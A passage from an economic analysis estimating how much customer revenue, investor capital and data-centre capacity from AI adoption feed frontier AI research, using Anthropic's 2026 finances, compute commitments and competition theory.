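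But customers may be paying for research that would have gone ahead anyway. With that much cash, Anthropic can pay for any experiment it has the chips to run, so an extra million dollars of sales this month may stay in the bank. Investors' money and customers' money are interchangeable once they are in the same account, so the reply to the sceptics shows that revenue now pays most of Anthropic's bill, but not that the bill would have been smaller without it. How far investors would have stayed if sales had disappointed depends on κ, the outside capital that each customer dollar attracts.

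How much a government's adoption policy adds to research funding also depends on which customers it helps. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026 supplied 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. They paid about $2.2 million each on average, while the other 40 million or so customers paid about $230 each. Since the average large customer brought in more than 9,000 times as much as the average small one, a policy that helped a few hundred big companies use coding agents could send more money to research than one that bought subscriptions for every teacher in a medium-sized country.

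### A range for ρ

The yearly ratios in the table are too high to use as ρ, because investors paid for part of the research. The share of revenue left after paying to serve customers sets an upper limit on ρ. In 2025 Anthropic had about 40 cents of each customer dollar left, so at least 50 of the 91 cents it spent on research compute per dollar of revenue must have come from other sources. In the first half of 2026 it had more than 80 cents left, but that money also had to cover salaries, marketing and all other expenses.

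The change in spending as sales grew is a closer guide to how much customer revenue goes into research. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $15.1 billion and its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $6.6 billion, or 44 cents per extra dollar of revenue. Part of that increase paid for serving models to customers. If research took 60 percent of compute spending in early 2025, as Epoch's figures for the whole year imply, and two-thirds in early 2026, spending on research compute rose by about $4.6 billion, or 30 cents per extra dollar of revenue.

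Estimates for shorter periods vary around that figure. Total compute spending rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue from the first to the second quarter of 2026, and by 80 cents from the second to the third. If two-thirds of each increase went to research, research compute spending rose by 21 cents and then 53 cents per extra dollar. The two-thirds share is a guess for the third quarter, when Anthropic may have rented some of the short-term chips to keep up with user demand.

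These figures are still associations. Some of the growth in research would have happened without the extra sales, because investors would have paid for it or contracts had already fixed it. If that is true of half the growth, the low figure of 21 cents drops to about 10. Some research compute also goes towards making existing models cheaper to run rather than making models more capable. The figures are too low in one respect, because they count only computing and leave out researchers' pay, which is a large cost at a company that competes for a small number of specialists.

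A reasonable range for ρ at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore 0.1 to 0.5, with 0.3 as the middle estimate. This means an extra dollar of sales leads to 10 to 50 cents of additional spending on frontier research over the following year or two. Within a single quarter, the effect could be close to zero. At Google and Meta, which can pay for research from advertising revenue, ρ is probably at or below the bottom of the range.

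## Outside investment and long-term computing contracts

AI companies also spend money based on expected future sales. Investors buy shares because they expect customers to pay later, lenders advance money against long contracts, and cloud companies build data centres once a tenant has signed. κ is the outside capital for frontier research that each additional dollar of sales brings in, and its size depends on how much of this money comes in response to adoption.

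### One dollar of expected revenue

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, so investors paid roughly $22 for each dollar of annual revenue, up from the $20.50 that AllMind calculated for May in *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). They pay this much because they expect revenue to multiply.

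Suppose investors expect Anthropic to earn one more dollar of revenue a year because a large bank is about to start using its models. At 22 times revenue, the company is worth $22 more. Anthropic sold about 7.8 percent of the company in November, so it would collect about $1.70 of that increase before the bank had paid anything. In all, Anthropic (2026) received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven sell chips, memory or computing capacity, and would gain from larger orders.

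Anthropic can then use the $1.70 to rent chips. If it sets the money aside as the first year's rent on a five-year lease, the owner of the equipment can borrow about $7 against the lease to buy chips, because at 6 percent interest a promise to pay $1 a year for five years supports a loan of about $4.20. Anthropic still has to find $6.80 for the other four years, from customers or new investors.

Anthropic has financed chips in a similar way. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's sales surged. The largest part is a $34.5 billion loan package to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases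 them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders.

Broadcom, which benefits when customers install more TPUs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not protect. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that difference, because the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion in a similar way, and Google promised to cover part of the rent if it went unpaid.

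Other companies own most of the computing capacity Anthropic uses. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9 percent interest to pay rent.

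*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement for up to $20 billion of further financing from Google, which can defer part of it if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded these targets, and it had drawn none of the money by June. This agreement, at least, ties outside capital to adoption by contract.

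### What Anthropic owes if demand falls

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, most of them for compute and infrastructure. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

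Some of the commitments bind Anthropic more firmly than others. Its contracts with three cloud companies set minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the total of these minimums at $276.2 billion, about 31 percent of the November total. Either side can end the contracts with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after the first few months.

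| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

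Anthropic probably owes well over $276.2 billion regardless of demand, because a lease normally obliges the tenant to pay for the whole term. The $276.2 billion total also excludes a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and when.

Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay for computing. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, enough to cover roughly two months of the payments due over the next year.

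Anthropic tells investors in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue is about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in payments due. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. To keep compute spending at the third quarter's 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year then, three times the current rate. That requires growth of about 50 percent a year, far slower than its growth so far, but Anthropic could not make the payments without growing. New contracts would raise the revenue it needs.

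A company in this position has a strong reason to welcome a government adoption programme. A ministry that signed a ten-year contract would also do more to help Anthropic borrow than a business that paid the same amount each year, because lenders can count on the ministry's payments.

### Cloud companies' spending

Cloud companies treat signed contracts as a reason to build. At the end of September, Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion in outstanding orders, and Anthropic's minimum commitment made up about 19 percent of that. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest builders, together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

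For years these companies could pay for construction with cash from their other businesses. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the same four companies and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026, and found that capital spending was growing about 70 percent a year while cash from their operations was growing about 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would exceed operating cash in about the third quarter of 2026.

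Spending overtook operating cash flow on schedule. According to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in that quarter, Alphabet (Google's parent) $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four were about $26 billion short, not counting Oracle, whose spending had overtaken its operating cash flow earlier. Alphabet and Meta fell short sooner than Epoch's trends implied. Alphabet's shortfall included a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of TPU stock, so the quarter may exaggerate the change.

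Companies in this position have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares. After its October results, Alphabet's share price fell 12.6 percent, its largest one-day fall since it listed, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Weak advertising sales contributed to the fall.

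This weakens the assumption that advertising covers AI spending at Google and Meta, which underlies the low estimate of ρ for both companies. As they raise outside money, they will have to persuade investors that customers want the computing capacity, so AI sales may come to matter more to their research budgets.

### Whether money is the limit

Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that extra sales lead to extra research, because the leading companies may already have all the money they can use. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion of it. With the proceeds of its November share sales, it had about $250 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that price, $250 billion would buy more than six gigawatts outright, over three times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025.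 OpenAI has called compute the scarcest resource in AI.

Shortages are also delaying builders that have cash. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI chip production in 2025 was short of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Intel still blamed packaging and memory shortages for holding back its shipments. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

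That conclusion rests on one very successful company, Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to $47 billion in the five months to May 2026. Even so, lenders wanted Broadcom or Google to back most of the debt. OpenAI had more trouble with its own chip deal. The Information reported an $18 billion financing snag, with Broadcom unwilling to pay for production until Microsoft agreed to buy about 40 percent of the chips. The Information's write-up of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, describes capital as the main bottleneck. These firms borrow heavily to buy chips, so they feel borrowing costs sooner than Anthropic does.

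Most likely, chips currently limit the richest laboratories and money limits many of the others. But the richest laboratories have plenty of money because investors expect enormous sales. If investors stopped expecting them, money would soon limit every laboratory.

### Higher prices first, more chips later

If chips are scarce, some of the extra spending on them only raises their price. If a 1 percent rise in price increases the supply of chips by ε percent, then a 1 percent rise in total spending increases the number of chips bought by ε/(1 + ε) percent, and the rest goes to higher prices.

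The numbers here are invented but plausible. Over one year, ε might be 0.2 because factories are already running at full capacity, so only about 17 cents of each extra dollar would buy more chips. Over five years, chipmakers can build packaging lines and memory plants, and utilities can connect new sites. If that raises ε to 3, then 75 cents of each extra dollar would buy more chips.

The premium Anthropic pays for short-term compute, which Nolan (2026) also describes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, fits the short-run picture. The company's TPU orders for 2028 to 2031 fit the long-run picture because they give suppliers a reason to expand now. But expansion has limits even in the long run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already near $1 trillion a year, so a much faster rise in chip production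 would require dramatic changes in the economy.

In a shortage, a company can still get more chips by outbidding another buyer. Total frontier research stays about the same if Anthropic outbids OpenAI, but rises if Anthropic outbids an online shop that wanted the chips for product recommendations. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier laboratories, so they have many other users to outbid. Extra revenue can therefore raise frontier research within a year even if chip production doesn't increase, though each dollar buys less research than you would expect from the accounts.

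### An estimate of κ

The May funding round brought in about $1.40 for each dollar of Anthropic's annual revenue, and the November sales brought in about $1.70. These are averages, and κ should include only the money that results from extra sales and reaches frontier research within about two years.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share capital raised per dollar of annual revenue | $1.40 | $1.50 | $1.70 |
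| Portion that extra sales cause | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Portion spent within two years | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Portion of that spending on frontier research | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| κ | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The second row is a guess, because investors might have put in the same money anyway, and a company whose value rises can sell fewer shares instead of raising more. The third row takes into account that Anthropic had spent only about 7 percent of what it had raised by October 2026, but that its bills are about to grow quickly. The table leaves out loans, because companies repay them through rent, and rent is already in the compute spending used to estimate ρ.

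A reasonable range for κ is therefore from near zero to 0.5, with a middle estimate of about 0.15. Adding the middle estimate of 0.3 for ρ gives about 45 cents of frontier research spending for each additional dollar that reaches a company like Anthropic. The two estimates overlap slightly at Anthropic and more at OpenAI, because investors paid for some of the spending used to estimate ρ.

These figures apply to sales that investors expect to recur. A large one-off order, such as a ministry's purchase of software, would add little to a valuation based on future growth, so its κ would be close to zero. News about growth can have a much larger effect. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, explains that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. Revenue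 that grows 10 percent a month increases almost tenfold in two years, while revenue that grows 8 percent a month increases a little more than sixfold. A policy that convinced investors that hospitals everywhere would soon adopt AI could therefore bring in far more capital than its direct sales would suggest.

### If adoption fell

Slightly disappointing growth would probably change little at Anthropic. Amodei says the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

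A collapse in sales would be different, but its effect would still take time. Suppose Anthropic's sales halved to $34 billion a year, it signed no new contracts, and its costs other than compute stayed at about $20 billion a year. It would be about $57 billion short in the first year and about $100 billion short in each later year. Its cash, including proceeds from the November share sales, would last nearly three years. It could make the cash last longer by ending the SpaceXAI contracts, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

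In the meantime, the company would be paying for chips that customers were no longer using. It could switch the chips suited to research over to that work at almost no extra cost, so frontier research might hold steady or even rise for a while after adoption fell. Cuts to research would come later, when the company could not afford to replace old chips or sign contracts for the larger clusters its next models would need.

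Outside funding would shrink sooner. Google could defer the funding tied to revenue targets, and lenders would want higher interest or stronger guarantees. Cloud companies would have less reason to build, and those already spending more than they earn would face pressure to cut back. κ could therefore have a larger effect when sales fall than when they rise, because much of a valuation of 22 times revenue depends on growth that investors would no longer expect.

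If sales fell across the industry, the price of renting chips would fall too. Companies with other income, such as Google and Meta, could then do more research for the same money. So could a government that wanted to reach AGI but had been unable to get enough chips while customers were competing for them.

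## Whether data centres built for users also serve frontier research

A company that loses customers can move the chips that served them to research only if the chips, the building and the rental contract all allow it. These conditions also limit how much frontier research gains from data centres built for users.

### What training and serving need

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so engineers spread it over many. In training, each chip works through its part of the text, and then all the chips exchange results so that every copy of the weights changes in the same way. The chips repeat this many thousands of times, and one slow chip or cable holds up the rest, so training sites need very fast connections. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) calls the links between chips within a group "scale-up" and the network that joins all the groups in a cluster "scale-out". A company can also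 train across a few sites if fast fibre connects them and they exchange results less often.

Most research is less demanding than final training runs, which need the largest clusters but used less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Many other experiments fit in a small part of a data centre.

Serving needs less communication between chips, because one rack can hold a whole model and answer hundreds of people on its own. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The chips first process the whole question at once, and their computing speed limits this stage. They then write the answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time. Memory speed limits this second stage, because the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for every token.

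Fetching a model's weights takes as long for one user as for several hundred, so companies process many requests together. Epoch calculates that with questions of 8,000 tokens, a rack's output rises with each added request up to about 870 at once. With 25,000 tokens, which is typical of an AI agent, the limit falls to 130. Long agent conversations also fill the chips' fast memory, and SemiAnalysis notes that operators then have to move some data to slower storage.

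People notice delays, so companies like to have some of the chips that serve their models near users. Distance matters less for an agent that works alone for an hour.

### What can switch, and what it costs

Most AI chips can be used both to serve users and to do research. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes them as processors for the parallel arithmetic that both training and running models require, and Amazon designs its Trainium chips for both. In a suitable data centre, switching from serving users to research mostly involves software. Engineers stop sending requests to a block of machines, load different weights and start an experiment.

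Some capacity built for users cannot switch to research so easily. A few chips, such as Groq's, are for serving only. Older chips drop out of frontier training while they are still useful for serving. Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A site with a slow network can run small experiments but not a large training run, and upgrading the network means buying new switches and cables and shutting down machines to install them.

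Contracts can also prevent developers from switching machines from serving users to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the model developer may be unable to use those machines for research. Such machines made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The machines Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its customers may have been up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

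The largest cost of switching chips from serving customers to research is usually lost sales. At Anthropic, each dollar of serving compute came with at least $5.40 of revenue in the first half of 2026, so using those chips for an experiment instead would be very expensive.

Hardware is also improving faster for serving AI models than for computing in general. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The agent figure uses an index that also counts memory and the connections between chips, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* explains. New data centres are therefore better for running agents, though faster memory and connections help training too.

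### How much compute the leading labs use

The leading labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent.

Epoch AI's later estimates for the five labs, published in September 2026, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch ranks OpenAI first with 1.74 million, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million, but the ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have led. The five labs' share of all chips in use depends on how long chips take to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in use and the labs had 38 percent. If it takes six months, only 12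 million were in use and the labs had just over half.

The rest served smaller AI developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, scientific models and recommendation systems. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it to choose which advertisements and posts to show users or, in Google's case, rent it to cloud customers.

Much of the capacity that companies build to serve users never trains a frontier model. When Microsoft was planning to spend $80 billion a year on data centres, *Inference Magazine*'s *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argued that most of this compute would serve customers, because experiments bring in no money themselves and companies have to recover the cost of experiments from the profit on serving. The article expected those profits to be hard to make. Most cloud capacity still fits this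 description, but Anthropic's margins in 2026 could pay for a great deal of research.

A frontier lab can also rent capacity that someone else built for another purpose. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that Elon Musk's xAI had used for its own models. According to Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026), Anthropic was so short of capacity that it had been counting use during busy hours more heavily against subscribers' allowances. Lesser-known companies can supply capacity too. Some AI start-ups seemed to have rented too many servers, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

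Epoch expects the labs' share of the world's AI compute to rise, especially Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In its illustration, those two start with 20 percent between them, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. They would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could not keep growing faster than chip production, and it could keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubled its AI capital spending every year.

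### Users and researchers competing for chips

When a company cannot get more chips, the ones it uses to serve users are unavailable for research. OpenAI faced this in March 2025, when its new image generator became unexpectedly popular. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company moved "a bunch of compute" from research to users, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* treats his remarks partly as an excuse for falling behind Google. Brockman was also arguing for more data centres, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, his account is unusually direct evidence that serving users can take computing power away from research.

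The episode also suggests that free users crowd out more research than paying users, because they use chips but bring in little money. Policies that spread free chatbots could therefore slow the supplier's research, while policies that help businesses buy coding agents could speed it up.

Companies sometimes supply researchers before some customers. On its January 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said that when AI chips are short, it gives new ones first to its own Copilot products, then to its research teams, and the rest to cloud customers. If it had given cloud customers all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters, its cloud business would have grown by more than 40 percent instead of 39. OpenAI also shut down a product, video generation, in 2026. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman explained that the company was betting on its core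 language models.

The shortage has lasted. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them about 3.4-fold, although it called the comparison highly uncertain. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent that year. In July, Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that demand for Microsoft's cloud still exceeded supply and that the company earned money from new capacity immediately.

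### How serving can help research

Large orders give chipmakers a reason to expand. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital investment that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Each generation of chips also does more computation per dollar. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its 2016 flagship but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Sales to ordinary users helped pay for the design of such chips, and frontier labs benefit.

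Data centres built for users can also do part of the work of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained further on scored attempts at tasks. Generating those attempts uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does, so it does not need the network that a large training run needs. This matters more now that labs rely on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores on its index improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Labs turned to reinforcement learning at roughly that time, though the timing does not prove that the method caused the faster improvement.

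Researchers also use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and the chips that run these agents do the same work as chips that serve software companies. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month, though that growth cannot continue for long. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's serving compute could support about 7 million digital workers on the tasks that AI could do. By October 2026, Epoch AI thought that the world's data centres could eventually support more AI agents than the United States has workers. It also judged that AI could not yet automate AI research, so most of these agents could not replace a human researcher.

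Users also supply training data. A coding agent's sessions contain real problems and evidence of which solutions worked, but privacy terms often prevent companies from training on what business customers send them.

### A one-gigawatt site divided three ways

If a frontier company rents a data centre whose Nvidia equipment draws one gigawatt, it gets about 945,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's estimate of about 945 per megawatt. A site full of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would provide about 754,000.

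The table compares three ways of dividing the site. It measures research in training runs the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known run. The calculation assumes that each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a fifth of its rated peak. The serving figures scale down Epoch's estimate for agent requests of 128,000 tokens. The last column assumes that the serving chips run experiments during the 30 percent of the time, mostly at night, when they would otherwise be idle.

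| Research / serving | H100-equivalents for research | Days for a Grok 4-sized run | Tokens written for agents each second | Research share using idle hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 25% | 709,000 | 20 | 14 million | 82.5% |
| 50% / 50% | 473,000 | 31 | 27 million | 65% |
| 25% / 75% | 236,000 | 61 | 41 million | 47.5% |

If customer demand cut research's share of the site from half to a quarter, the training run would take a month longer. Newer frontier runs are probably larger than Grok 4's, because training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times as large would take about five months on half the site and ten on a quarter, so the company would probably want a second site.

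Idle hours would make up for much of the loss, but only in work that can stop and start, such as reinforcement learning attempts and small experiments. A large training run is a poor fit because it needs the same thousands of chips for weeks.

Customers could also pay for the second site. Anthropic earns at least $5.40 in revenue for each dollar of serving compute, so if ρ is 0.3, each dollar of chips serving customers leads to about $1.60 of research spending over the next year or two. OpenAI earned only about $1.60 in revenue for each dollar of serving compute in 2025, partly because it has so many free users. With the same ρ, that would lead to about 50 cents of research spending.

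### How large crowding out is

The estimate of ρ already accounts for any chips that Anthropic moved from its researchers to its customers, because it measures the growth in research spending that remained after the company had served those customers. The research that a policy crowds out, δ, should therefore include only research lost elsewhere, so that the same loss is not counted twice.

Most of that loss comes from chips that go to buyers outside the frontier companies, such as a ministry that runs an open-weight model in its own building. The size of the loss depends on how quickly factories can expand, how many of the ministry's chips the frontier labs would otherwise have used, and how many of those would have gone to research.

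Suppose other buyers keep their total spending the same. If ε, the price elasticity of chip supply, is 0.2 within a year, about 83 percent of the ministry's chips would otherwise have gone to those buyers. If ε is 3 over five years, the share falls to 25 percent. Labs would lose chips in proportion to their share of the market, but the richest labs can outbid most other customers and so would lose less.

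| | Late 2026 | About 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips taken from other buyers | 83% | 25% |
| Share of those that frontier labs would have used | 20–45% | 40–80% |
| Share of the labs' chips used for research | 55% | 50% |
| Research lost per dollar of chips sold to others | 9–21 cents | 5–10 cents |

These are rough estimates, with the lost chips valued at the price before the ministry placed its order. For late 2026, 15 cents is a reasonable middle estimate.

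In the export example with invented numbers, frontier companies received $1.5 billion of additional sales. The middle estimates of ρ and κ together imply 45 cents of research per dollar, so those sales would lead to $675 million of research. If another $2.5 billion of the additional sales were chips for other users, the programme would crowd out about $375 million of research, and the net gain would be $300 million. A programme that sold only chips would reduce frontier research in the short run.

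Sales by the frontier companies themselves crowd out far less research. Anthropic needs less than 18 cents of serving compute for each dollar of revenue, so even if it took all of that compute from other buyers, other labs would lose research worth less than 3 cents.

Over five years, larger orders may also make chips cheaper. An order that adds 1 percent to world demand would leave every other buyer with about 0.25 percent fewer chips. If the larger volume lowered chip prices by 0.25 percent, those buyers could afford as many chips as before. This would require prices to fall about 16 percent each time total production doubled, which is plausible for a manufactured product, though memory shortages could prevent it. With a steeper fall, δ would be slightly negative, so chip sales to other users would add to frontier research.

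Epoch AI judged in *AI in 2030* that compute for both training and serving models could keep growing to 2030, with chips and energy among the most likely obstacles. If those obstacles meant that a 1 percent rise in price increased chip supply by only 1 percent over five years, half the chips bought for users' data centres would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Each dollar spent on chips for users would then crowd out 10 to 20 cents of research, about as much as in late 2026.

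## Competition for customers and the pressure to release stronger models

Adoption could speed up the frontier race through commercial pressure alone, even if it funded no research and supplied no chips. The strength of this pressure depends on whether customers choose models for their ability or price, and on how quickly lower-priced competitors can copy an advance.

### Larger markets

Inventing a drug costs the same whether a thousand patients or a million will take it, so a larger market makes more research projects worth starting. In theory, companies keep starting projects until they no longer expect the next one to earn back its cost.

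Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, tested this idea with changes in the American population. As a population ages, the number of potential buyers rises for some kinds of drug and falls for others, for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. If companies then bring out more drugs of the kinds with more buyers, market size is probably the cause. In a January 2004 draft, they found that a 1 percent larger market led to about 5 percent more new non-generic drugs. According to Marginal Revolution's *Price Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (2004), the effect in the published version was about 4 percent.

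AI companies also pay most of the cost of a new product before anyone buys it, so the same reasoning should apply to them. The size of the effect is harder to apply, because Acemoglu and Linn counted drugs, not research spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 37 cents on research compute per dollar of revenue. If 1 percent more revenue led to 4 percent more research, each extra dollar from customers would bring about $1.48 of research, and investors would have to pay for much of it. The middle estimate of ρ, 30 cents, implies that 1 percent more revenue would lead to only about 0.8 percent more research.

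A larger market may also attract some kinds of research more than others. In 2006 Medicare Part D began to cover prescription drugs for older Americans, which enlarged the market for the drugs they take. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) found that market size had no causal effect in the following decade on biomedical research, which produces the discoveries that lead to later drugs. Drug companies may still develop more products when demand rises. In AI the same companies do both research and product development, so the two are probably less separate. Still, a large new group of hospital customers might lead to more work on medical products than on better training methods.

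### Close rivals and distant ones

An adoption policy can also change how hard companies compete, for example by making ministries reopen their contracts every year. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that more competition raises innovation up to a point and then lowers it.

Their explanation depends on how far apart the companies are. Suppose two companies have equally good products and each earns $4 billion a year, while either would earn $10 billion if it moved ahead. Moving ahead is then worth $6 billion. If customers become more willing to switch, the equal companies may earn only $1 billion each, while a company that is ahead still earns $9 billion, so moving ahead is worth $8 billion. But for a company that has fallen behind and earns nothing, the value of catching up falls from $4 billion to $1 billion, so it may give up.

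Competition therefore pushes evenly matched firms to innovate but discourages those that have fallen behind. When competition is fierce, evenly matched firms try so hard to get ahead that one soon does, and the industry then spends most of its time with a leader and a discouraged laggard. Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on British companies' US patents and found the predicted pattern, in which innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. They also predicted that firms under debt pressure may innovate more, which could apply to AI companies with large fixed payments for compute.

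The leading AI companies look like close rivals, so more competition among them should speed up their research. Anthropic was ahead in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but the lead could be short-lived because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. OpenAI had regained ground by the end of the summer. xAI, which now rents data centres to Anthropic, may be a laggard that competition discourages from trying to catch up.

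The theory also fits AI less well because AI leaders keep training new models while they are ahead. In its simplest version, a laggard can always copy the leader's previous step, so the leader gains nothing from a second advance until the laggard catches up. AI leaders may expect rivals to catch up before the next model is ready, or they may want the new model for their own research.

### Capability and price

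Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 offers some evidence that customers move to more capable models. Its revenue growth slowed sharply, and Mowshowitz connects this with a period when its models did practical work less well than rivals' models. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. But he also mentions customers' concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model retains data, and claims that demand dips in the summer. Chips were also scarce. The slowdown was smaller in dollars than in percentages, with revenue rising by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

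Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic tells investors its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as also warning that Anthropic will lose without AI that improves AI. Both statements should be discounted somewhat, because companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335.

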